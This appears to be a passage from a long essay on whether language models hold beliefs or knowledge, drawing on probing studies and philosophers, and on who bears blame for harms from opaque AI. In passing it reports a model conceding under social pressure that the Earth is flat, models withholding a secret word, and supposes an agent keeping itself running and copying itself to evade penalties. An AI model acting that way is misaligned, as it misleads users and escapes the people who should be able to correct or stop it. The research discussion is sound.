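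Belief is the hardest condition, and Broersen defines it more strictly than usual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English-speaking philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case. This doesn't require uncertainty or active reflection. People believe they have heads, for example, without ever having made up their minds about it. Whether Gemma knows who makes the B58 therefore depends largely on whether it takes Volvo to be the maker, and philosophers disagree about what that involves.

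### Belief as representation and belief as behaviour

Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* contrasts two views of belief. Representationalists hold that a person believes something when a representation with that content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, hold that believing something is a matter of tending to act, think and feel in the way typical of that belief. He wrote in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that representationalism is probably the dominant view.

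A representationalist would ask whether anything in Gemma's activations represents the fact that Volvo makes the bus and, if so, what role it plays. A dispositionalist would look at how Gemma responds in many situations, and its responses are mixed. It usually names BMW, but when researchers asked whether a proposed answer was correct, it was very likely to say yes to either Volvo or BMW.

Schwitzgebel calls cases like this in-between belief and considers his view's ability to describe them an advantage. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his version of dispositionalism fails. A representationalist could also describe Gemma's case, for example as two conflicting representations, with the prompt determining which one shapes the answer.

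Schwitzgebel objects mainly that representationalism assumes too much about how a mind is built, including that one can specify which representation is responsible for a given behaviour. Interpretability researchers also have difficulty specifying this, as the thousands of competing explanations for the XOR network showed. But dispositionalism is also awkward to apply to models, because the typical pattern for a belief includes feelings, such as surprise on learning that it was false. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) mentions that Schwitzgebel has suggested a modified concept, "belief*", to avoid the question of whether models are conscious.

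### Four requirements for a belief inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) offers the most specific proposal for models. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier shown that probes for truth failed on negated sentences, and they wanted to say what a successful probe would have to find.

They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs don't work on it. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts. Suppose she pays $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if an event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it does not, where $x$ is the probability the person states. If the person's real degree of belief is $p$, the expected payment is

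$$p\left[1-(1-x)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-x^2\right]$$

which is highest when $x = p$. Someone who is 70% sure expects 79 cents for saying so and only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care. On the other hand, researchers with the weights can read and alter every activation, which nobody can do with a human brain.

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal label that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They treat such a label as a belief to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

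Accuracy means that the mark is mostly right about things the model should have learned. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does well, and true beliefs explain this better than false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, since a developer could train a model on nothing but lies. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test. But accuracy can be tested only where people agree on the answers. That excludes claims such as "humans have free will" and "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins", although people might particularly like to know what a model believes about them.

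Coherence means that a model's marks are consistent with each other. If a model marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark the negation as false, and it should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. The marks should also cover combinations of sentences, such as two facts joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, a model should mark the number of stars in the Milky Way as either odd or even, but not both, and researchers can check this without knowing the count. Coherence is not enough by itself, because what most people believe can be about as coherent as what is true.

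Uniformity means that researchers can read the mark in the same way for every subject. If one direction in latent space means "true" for cities and the opposite direction means "true" for numbers, the mark is not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some evidence against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark found different directions for ordinary and negated statements about cities. They also say that the requirement exists for the researchers' benefit. A better method might reveal a pattern where current probes find none, so a model could come to meet the requirement without changing, which is reasonable for a measurement standard but odd for a theory of what belief is.

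Use means that the mark affects the model's output in the way a belief should. In one of their imagined examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model might recommend a newspaper instead. Testing for use is hard because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs would help a model both to inform and to deceive, but it would write opposite things in each case. Gemma's wrong answer therefore does not prove that it lacked the right belief.

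Gemma meets these requirements only in part. The probe ranked the answers correctly but scored even the right ones below 0.5, and ranking answers correctly is a weaker result than classifying each one as true or false. The result also does not show whether Gemma meets the requirements of coherence and use.

### Finding attitudes as well as concepts

Chalmers sets researchers the broader goal of finding a model's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing a proposition like "it is hot outside". Most current methods find only concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even if a method found a complete proposition, the model might believe it, aim to make it true, or be assuming it for the sake of argument. The word lists from the Jacobian lens have this limitation.

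Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that would record a system's attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes one thing also implicitly believes countless others, such as that either it or some other claim is true. He suggests restricting the log to active or important attitudes, and expects even this limited log to take decades.

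Chalmers draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind to decide what a state represents. A state may represent whatever it carries information about, as a neuron that fires in response to edges represents edges. Or it may represent whatever best explains how the system uses it. Probes rely on the first principle and interventions on the second, and he notes that philosophers increasingly combine them. His best example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. A probe could detect from the network's activations whether there was a black piece on a given square. When the researchers changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

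Another of his examples is closer to the applicant's case. Feng and colleagues built one probe for names, another for countries, and a third that detects which name goes with which country. Together, the three probes can recover a statement such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activations. A similar probe for names and criminal records might distinguish a man with a conviction from a man whose name appears near the word "conviction". It would work only for relations that researchers had thought of in advance. It also would not show whether the model believed the statement or was only repeating the prompt.

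Chalmers also separates dispositional beliefs from active ones. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep. He suggests that a model's dispositional beliefs are in its weights, while its active judgements are in its activations. This matters for Gemma because the probe read activations for answers that someone had supplied, not the activations that produced "BMW". Gemma may have a dispositional belief about Volvo that becomes active only when the name appears, much as a person can fail to recall a name but recognise it at once.

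However, Gemma's behaviour looks more like having no stable belief than having a false one. It names BMW but agrees to both companies, and Chalmers suggests that a model has a false belief if it consistently gives the same wrong answer, and no stable belief if its answer depends on the prompt.

Some people would object that a program cannot believe anything. Chalmers replies that researchers can study "generalised" attitudes, which do not require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the current temperature and has a target. Chalmers thinks there are several related concepts of belief and that arguments over which is the real one are partly about words.

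### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, avoids the concept of belief and instead applies an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990, when neural networks were much simpler. Tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A traditional database program has explicit knowledge because it stores "Paris is the capital of France" as a record and looks it up. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to match the rule. A network that tells cats from dogs may conform to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, and its answers alone don't show which rule it relies on, if either.

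A system can tacitly know a rule without storing a record of it, but the system must do more than behave as the rule predicts. Budding explains Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

The first condition, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs mean something. Budding considers it met because a language model's inputs and outputs are words.

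The main condition is causal systematicity, which requires that a network's responses to inputs with a common meaning have a common internal cause. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" should both lead to "Paris" through the same mechanism. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would give the same answers without meeting the condition. Researchers can tell the two kinds of network apart by changing their internal mechanisms. A change to the shared mechanism should alter every answer about the Eiffel Tower and none about the Brandenburg Gate, whereas a change to one memorised link should affect only one sentence.

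The last condition, syntactic structure (in a sense unrelated to grammar), requires that inputs with the same meaning share some physical property that sends them to the same mechanism. For example, one pattern of activity might be present whenever an input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

Davies thought neural networks failed this last condition. They represent a word as a pattern across many units, and the pattern changes with context, so the pattern for "coffee" is slightly different in "drinking coffee" and in "a cup of coffee". If the inputs have no property in common, nothing guarantees that the network will process them in the same way, so causal systematicity fails too.

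Budding replies that the inputs do not need an identical property. In a language model, words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together, and she argues that closeness is enough to send them to the same mechanism. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a network can process two nearby vectors very differently. She may not need this weaker condition in simple cases, because the lookup table described at the start gives a token the same vector in every prompt, so two sentences that both contain "Eiffel Tower" share identical initial vectors for those words. The condition matters more for descriptions like "the iron tower built for the 1889 fair", where the model has to infer the subject from context.

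Budding's evidence for a shared mechanism is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited weights in the middle layers of GPT-J. After they changed the location of the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model also gave the new location when they rephrased the question, and described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, since some edits failed to carry over and others affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers can work about as well, so the experiment may not have located the mechanism. Chalmers adds that after an edit that moved the tower to Rome, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the model had stored something narrower than the fact.

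Tacit knowledge in this sense does not have to be true. The edited model would tacitly "know" that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. If a single mechanism produces the answer "BMW" to all sorts of questions about the B58, Gemma tacitly knows something false. A correct representation that never influenced its output would not count as tacit knowledge. Gemma agreed to "Volvo Buses", so a second mechanism may link the bus to Volvo, but nobody has looked for it. Budding accepts that some philosophers would not call any of this knowledge and leaves that question open.

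### Reasons to avoid the word

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) compares asking a man called Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob knows that someone is asking, wants to inform them, and could check a map or be argued out of his answer. The language model at the core of the chatbot calculates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow a phrase is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" does not amount to knowing a fact. He accepts that a model stores knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but storing knowledge in this way does not involve believing it.

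Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, says that his caution about the word "belief" was advice on how to use words and that he never meant to make a claim about the ultimate nature of belief. People often read him as claiming that models are only word predictors and so can't have beliefs. The word belongs first of all to creatures that can check whether a pot is full and then change what they say. It fits a bare language model badly and a chatbot somewhat better. Less caution is needed for systems that can see images, look up web pages or run programs, and even less for robots.

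Many current systems search the web and run code, which puts them well above the chatbot in the Burundi example. A system that looked up the B58 and corrected "BMW" to "Volvo" would be doing something close to what Shanahan describes. Gemma could not look anything up and had to answer from its weights. Shanahan would presumably say that Gemma stores information about Volvo and that calling this a belief is misleading.

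His 2022 paper also makes the stronger claim that the internal mechanisms of a bare language model "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth". Herrmann and Levinstein object that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they came to track the truth because doing so helped. Researchers can test whether models do the same, and the probe by von Klinski and colleagues, which kept working when truth conflicted with instructions, is some evidence that they can.

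Broersen is willing to say, for practical purposes, that a chatbot knows what it states in the sense that a book contains knowledge, but he denies that it acts on this knowledge. A chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly, including obscure ones, and then make an illegal move. He thinks this happens because it learned the rules from texts about rules and the moves from records of games, and nothing connects the two. More training would make the mismatch rarer without creating a connection.

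He supports this with a thought experiment. Suppose someone trained a model on books that state the wrong rules of chess but contain games played by the right ones. The model would learn both and contradict itself without difficulty, whereas a human reader would notice the problem. This shows that predicting the next token does not guarantee a link between what a model states and what it does, though such a link may still form. If a model has to predict both the rules and the games with a limited number of weights, and the two agree, using one representation for both could well need fewer weights than using two.

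The fact-editing experiments also count against the strongest version of Broersen's claim, because one change to the weights altered both the stated location of the Eiffel Tower and the travel advice that depended on it. Broersen could answer that advice is only another kind of statement. He concedes in a footnote that stated information does guide behaviour in the case of the hidden instructions developers give a chatbot.

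His view gives the clearest verdict on Gemma, but only because he assumes that a model's statements can be taken at face value as what it knows, and that a model cannot lie. Gemma's text would then be the only evidence of its knowledge, and a correct representation behind a wrong answer could not count as knowledge. This is hard to accept because researchers have taught models a secret word and then recovered it from models that would not state it.

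### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

If Broersen were right, a model's statements about an uncertain event should be a poor guide to its decisions about that event, except where the training texts happened to align the two. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well statements predict decisions, using 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player is the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will give the higher result.

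For each case they asked a model 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, either as a number or on a scale. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief $z$, lies behind all 16 answers. The probability of a "yes" to decision $j$ follows the rule

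$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $\beta_j$ sets how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and $\alpha_j$ sets where the model switches from "no" to "yes". Suppose a bet wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one otherwise, so it is worth taking when the probability that the player is the werewolf is above 1/3. With the made-up values $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 1.39$, a model accepts the bet 20% of the time when $z$ is 0.2, half the time when $z$ is 1/3, and 80% of the time when $z$ is 0.5.

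They estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing gives 50%. The predictions stayed accurate for new ways of framing a decision and for areas not used to fit the rule. They were much less accurate for weaker models, which also switched at different points when the same decision appeared as a bet, as a probability threshold or as a choice between two kinds of error. The strongest models mostly did not. Using two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

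For capable models, this is good evidence that talk of belief is useful, and some philosophers consider this sort of evidence sufficient for attributing belief. On an interpretationist view, a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder do not claim to have settled what belief is. Their results also don't completely refute Broersen, who would attribute the match between words and decisions to the human texts a model learned from. They measured answers without changing anything inside the models, so they can't show a causal link between the words and the decisions.

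A model's beliefs can be partly temporary. In one experiment, two models reasoned about a case several times and gave a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which reasoning the model had written. So some degrees of belief belong to a model in a particular conversation rather than to its weights.

The method reveals little about knowledge that a model does not express, because it infers $z$ from outputs alone. For the B58, it would produce whatever degree of belief best fitted Gemma's answers. If Gemma named BMW but also accepted Volvo, a single number might fit badly, and the conclusion would be that Gemma has no clear belief. The study also concerned uncertain judgements based on information in the prompt, and these may behave differently from facts stored in the weights.

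### Beliefs that give way under pressure

People hold on to some beliefs even when they lose an argument about them. Someone who cannot answer a clever sceptic does not usually conclude that the Earth might be flat. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to any beliefs in this way. They chose five facts, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and tried to talk models out of them over 20 turns. They offered no evidence against the facts. Instead, they appealed to friendship and trust, and they got the model to admit that it could not verify its sources, then used this admission against the fact.

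All eight models from October 2025 eventually accepted the false claim or declined to judge. So did the eight successors tested in February 2026, though some resisted much longer and were less affected by appeals to friendship. Many first agreed that their confidence was only a product of their training, then stopped defending the fact. In one conversation, GPT-4o accepted that the Earth is flat and then described how the horizon and the stars would work on a flat Earth.

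The scoring makes the models look less stable than they may be. Each conversation was run five times, and a turn counted as a failure if the model gave way or declined to judge in any run. Sokol and colleagues did not test whether less important beliefs would have given way sooner, a result that would show the five facts had some protection. They also did not try the same script on people. Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements do not specify how long a belief must last, so a model could have beliefs without having core ones.

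More importantly, the test observed only text. A person who tells an insistent friend that the Earth is flat may not believe it, and a model's activations might still indicate that the Earth is round while it writes the opposite. Sokol and colleagues suggest probing models when they give in. The outcome is hard to predict, since Burns and colleagues' probe stayed accurate when misleading prompts made one model's answers worse. If the probe's output changed along with the text, the models would seem to have lost the belief; otherwise, they would seem only to have stopped expressing it.

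### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Account | Does Gemma know or believe that Volvo makes the B58? | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Justified true belief | Only if it believes it | An agreed account of belief |
| Dispositionalism | It is an in-between case | Its answers to many more questions about the bus |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Possibly, to some degree | Tests of coherence and use |
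| Chalmers | Perhaps, as a belief that was inactive when it answered | Activations recorded as it writes "BMW" |
| Budding | Only if a shared mechanism leads to "Volvo" | Edits that change all the related answers |
| Shanahan | It stores the information, but "believes" is misleading | A system that can check and correct itself |
| Broersen | No, because it states something else | Nothing about its activations |
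| Smolin and Wilder | Only if this predicts its answers | More answers and decisions |

One experiment could resolve several of these disagreements. Researchers would record Gemma's activations as it writes "BMW", without supplying any candidate answers, and look for the signal that favours Volvo. They would then strengthen that signal and check whether Gemma names Volvo and whether it changes its answers to related questions, such as whether the B58 is a bus or an engine.

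If the signal were absent until someone mentioned Volvo, Gemma would resemble a person who can recognise a name but not recall it. If it were present but had no effect, Budding would have no reason to speak of tacit knowledge, and Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use would not be met. If it affected other answers but was outweighed by "BMW" in this one, there would be a much stronger case that Gemma knew the answer and gave a different one. A more ordinary possibility is that Gemma represents the facts about the bus and BMW's engine correctly but misread the question.

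No result would satisfy everyone. Someone who thinks that belief requires feelings, a body or a deliberate act of commitment can accept every measurement and still deny that Gemma believes anything. Someone who defines a model's knowledge as what it states will not be persuaded by evidence from its activations. These people disagree about which concept to use, and that choice can reasonably depend on the purpose. A user who wants to predict a chatbot's decisions may need only Smolin and Wilder's single number. A regulator who wants to know whether a model had the applicant's clean record available when it accused him needs to know what was active in the model at that moment and what effect that activity had.

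## Moral responsibility when no one could see what the model represented

Suppose the regulator finds a signal for the applicant's clean record, and it was active when the model generated the accusation against him. Nobody at the developer or the employer could have seen that signal at the time. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on what they knew and could control, and the discovery does not obviously change either.

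### The two conditions for blame

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and was sufficiently aware of what she was doing. They call the second requirement the epistemic condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains it with a man called John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. This starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. Four kinds of awareness seem to matter to whether John is to blame: that he is starting a treadmill with Mary on it, that this is wrong or at least harmful, what could happen to her, and that he could do something else. If he took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse.

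The excuse fails if John is to blame for his own ignorance, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet or never read the warning sign above the button. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that he is to blame for it only if he knew at that earlier point that he was doing wrong, which would excuse most people who do harm in ignorance. William FitzPatrick instead blames him if he could reasonably have been expected to find out, given his abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a fault such as laziness or overconfidence. Neil Levy objects that someone who sees nothing wrong with his own habits has no reason, from his own point of view, to investigate. But FitzPatrick's test is closer to how people ordinarily assign blame, and easier to apply to organisations, where perhaps nobody ever knowingly did wrong.

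Opaque models make both conditions harder to meet. A recruiter who asks a model to summarise a job application controls the request, but she doesn't control whether the summary falsely mentions a conviction, or know that it will. The developer's engineers chose the training procedure, but they did not write that sentence or know that the model would produce it. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern in which developers can't see how a model reaches its conclusions, users can't fully control it, and organisations often struggle to trace its decisions afterwards.

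### Four meanings of "it was known"

After a harm, people often claim that the danger "was known". The claim can have at least four meanings, which need different evidence and support different kinds of blame:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Whom it could help to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The model represented it | Activations that track the fact and affect the answer | Nobody, unless a model can deserve blame |
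| The developer knew | Test results, incident reports, internal messages | The developer, for releasing the model or failing to warn |
| The deploying organisation knew | The developer's warnings, complaints, its own trials | The organisation, for how it used the model |
| The user knew | What she saw on the screen, her training | The user, for relying on the answer |

The second claim may seem to follow from the first, since the developer owns the model and could have printed out every activation. Many philosophers think a person can be blameworthy for failing to act on something she knew but wasn't thinking about, as when a babysitter forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food. One might argue that a developer knows whatever its model represents in the same way the babysitter knew about the allergy.

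The comparison fails because the babysitter had learned about the allergy herself and could have recalled it. No engineer had ever learned about the applicant's record, so none could have recalled it. A closer comparison is a company that stores a million letters in a language none of its staff can read. The company may be at fault for keeping letters it can't read, or for acting on a machine's summaries of them, but its staff don't know what the letters contain.

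"The developer knew" is also ambiguous. One engineer may have seen the model invent convictions during testing, while the manager who approved the release had not heard about it. There are also often more organisations involved than the table shows. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language models, distinguishes the providers of a model from the integrators who build products on it, the deployers who put those products into use, and the people who oversee them.

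### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap". Matthias argues that responsibility for ordinary machines depends on control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user expects that. This way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody operating the lift chose this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control over some of their actions to be responsible for them.

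The lift keeps learning while people use it, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates. Its developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use, although customers may add instructions or documents that change its behaviour. Matthias also states that nobody can see what information a neural network stores or lacks. Researchers can now use probes and other tools to read some of the stored information, but they still cannot establish what a network lacks, because a poor probe can miss information that is there.

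A harm can have no culprit without leaving a responsibility gap. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and the long signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The applicant's case is more troubling because it seems somebody should answer for it.

### Many hands and several gaps

In 1996, before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum gave a different account of how blame disappears. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she took a person to be blameworthy for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Computing makes such blame hard to assign in several ways. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused what, a problem known as "many hands". Developers treat bugs as inevitable, so errors no longer look like anyone's fault. People blame the computer.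 Companies own the software but disclaim responsibility for it in their terms of service. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the argument for machine learning.

Suppose the developer's tests showed that its model sometimes invents criminal records. A second company built a recruitment tool on the model and left the developer's warning out of its own manual. The employer told its recruiters to reject anyone with a conviction, and a busy recruiter rejected an applicant over an invented one without checking. None of these people knew the applicant's record was clean, yet each did something one could reasonably criticise. The fault is shared among so many people that each bears only a little of it, and an investigation with access to everyone's records could do a lot about that. It would not help with Matthias's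 lift, where no one is at fault.

"Hallucination" can now serve as an excuse for errors, as "bug" once did. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite theoretical results suggesting that models will always invent some things, and conclude that organisations have to manage the problem instead of waiting for it to go away. If they are right, inevitability is a poor excuse, because a company that knows errors will occur has good reason to prepare for them.

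Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. His is a gap in culpability, where everyone has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their own decisions to each other. The paper's example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. A gap in public accountability arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor wrote the software and won't disclose how it works. The last gap concerns preventing future harm. Engineers and managers may not realise that this is part of their job, or may lack the skill or motivation to do it.

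This division helps show how much a better method of reading activations could achieve. It might let the recruiter give the applicant a real explanation, but it would not make a contractor open its files or a manager care about false accusations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool is enough to close every gap. They also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, though opaque systems make them worse.

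### Foreseeing a rate of error

One reply to Matthias is that a developer can foresee how often its model will go wrong without foreseeing each error. Suppose that in testing, a recruitment tool invents a conviction in one of every 2,000 summaries, and employers will request 400,000 summaries a year. The developer should then expect about 200 false accusations a year, even though it can't predict who will be accused.

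Matthias anticipates this reply in a footnote and rejects it because a statistic about how many lifts work well is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to assign responsibility. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk even when they can't be sure how it will turn out. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight has to be. Some think that to be responsible for Mary's broken arm, John must have foreseen that she might break it, while others think it is enough that he foresaw that someone might get hurt. On the second view, which seems more plausible for products used by thousands of people, expecting the 200 accusations satisfies the epistemic condition.

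The developer is then to blame, if at all, for knowingly releasing a tool that would accuse someone like this man, not for knowingly accusing him. Releasing it was wrong only if the risk was unreasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if engineers have made failures as rare as is technically feasible and have kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs to be shown, because engineers have agreed standards of care for bridges, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI.

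That objection is stronger for some uses than for others. Perhaps nobody knows how much testing is enough for a general-purpose chatbot, but when a tool reports that a named person has a conviction, somebody clearly should check the court record before rejecting him. Matthias's own example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer is harder, because he imagines it in rural areas with no pathologist to check its results. There, the error rate is about all anyone can know in advance, and it could be reasonable to use the machine anyway.

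The reply also depends on someone having measured the right thing. A rate from one group of users may not hold for another, and a developer can't estimate the frequency of a kind of error nobody has thought of. Even an accurate rate does little to explain to the applicant why the model accused him in particular. A rate of one in 2,000 may establish that the developer was careless, but it doesn't close the gap in moral accountability.

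### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can also agree to answer for a system before anything goes wrong. Matthias writes that someone who runs a machine according to its manual thereby accepts responsibility for the consequences. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes "shared responsibilization" for opaque medical systems. A hospital's medical director might formally promise to explain any errors by a diagnostic tool, compensate the patients and stop using the tool if it performs badly.

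Such a promise creates real duties, and victims would at least know whom to approach, but it doesn't necessarily create blame. If the director chose the tool carefully and monitored it well, patients could demand an explanation and an apology, but it would be odd to resent her as they would a negligent doctor. So a promise can make someone accountable without making them culpable. In many cases accountability may be enough, as when a parent pays for a window that a child has broken.

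The arrangement can also be unfair. A hospital might make a nurse "responsible" for checking the tool's advice but give her thirty seconds per patient and no authority to overrule it. She would be convenient to blame but have almost no control. Mao and colleagues require that at least one person keep both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. Nobody at present understands how a model computes its answers, so a more realistic reading is that this person should know what the system is for, how often it fails and in what circumstances, and should be able to switch it off. The director could meet this standard, but the nurse could not.

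### Human minds are opaque too

Patients hold doctors to account even though nobody can read a doctor's mind either. Matthias acknowledges in another footnote that we can't see what other people know, intend and believe, and he describes examinations and psychological tests as ways of coping with this. If opacity alone prevented responsibility, it would excuse everyone who works with other people.

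But when a doctor misses an emergency, the person who may deserve the blame is the one whose mind we can't read. She can say what she was thinking, admit a mistake and feel guilty about it. When a model misses one, the candidates for blame are the people around it, who are more like the hospital that employed the doctor. We blame a hospital if it fails to check a doctor's qualifications, supervise her or act on complaints, but we don't expect it to know her every thought.

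Some differences between supervising a model and supervising a person strengthen the developer's excuse, and others weaken it. A medical examination works partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones, so a doctor who recognises a heart attack in the exam will probably recognise one in a badly spelled message. The failures of probes and judgements on reworded statements suggest that models are less predictable in this respect. A blind spot in one model also affects every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's blind spot usually doesn't. However, a developer can run the same case through a model thousands of times with small changes and inspect every activation, which a hospital cannot do with a surgeon.

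The reply therefore works against the claim that opacity rules out responsibility, but it works less well against the feeling that something is missing when the thing that made the mistake can't answer for it. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* traces much of the disagreement to an older dispute about the importance of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment. People who think responsibility is chiefly about preventing and repairing harm can be satisfied with a well-supervised model, while those who think it is chiefly about resenting whoever wronged them may find nobody suitable to resent.

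### Whether the model could be responsible

One option is to blame the model. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that this would be a mistake. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to commit to an action and regard it as its own. Someone who deceives a friend does this, but someone who hits a bystander during an epileptic seizure does not. Commitment requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is broken, not mistaken. Keshet thinks that a language model's outputs, too, have meaning only because people interpret them.

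His title refers to the random draw at the end of each step. Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. A program that draws "Paris" with a probability of 0.72, and could have drawn "the" instead, has not weighed the two options. But this has little bearing on the computation that produces the probabilities, which is where anything resembling weighing reasons would happen. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, and this would not make the model any more or less of an agent.

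The argument therefore rests on his claim that nothing of the kind happens there. He supports it partly by pointing out that training rewards the prediction of text rather than truth or understanding. But the goal of training does not settle what a system came to do in order to reach it, as Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out in response to a similar argument by Shanahan. Keshet also addresses the objection that models behave as if they had beliefs. He replies that treating a system this way may help to predict it but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system.

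His description of how models handle moral claims is better supported. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. The models that stopped maintaining that the Earth is round after 20 turns of friendly pressure fit this description well. It is hard to see what it would mean for such a system to stand by its accusation against the applicant, or to regret it. But this evidence comes from particular models, and a more consistent model would weaken his argument.

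The strongest opposing view rejects the question of what a model really is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies grant for practical reasons, and argues that the bundle can be divided. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the damage it caused, because the owners are often far away or hidden behind other companies. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious, and a society could likewise make an AI agent subject to penalties without giving it a vote or deciding whether it has a mind. The paper's main example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it causes harm, there may be no one else to pursue.

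Leibo and colleagues also note that, in practice, an agent facing a penalty might copy itself and carry on under a new identity, so they consider registration and a requirement to hold money or insurance against possible damage. One might add that a company could set up thinly funded agents to take the blame for its own decisions, a new form of Nissenbaum's worry about blaming the computer.

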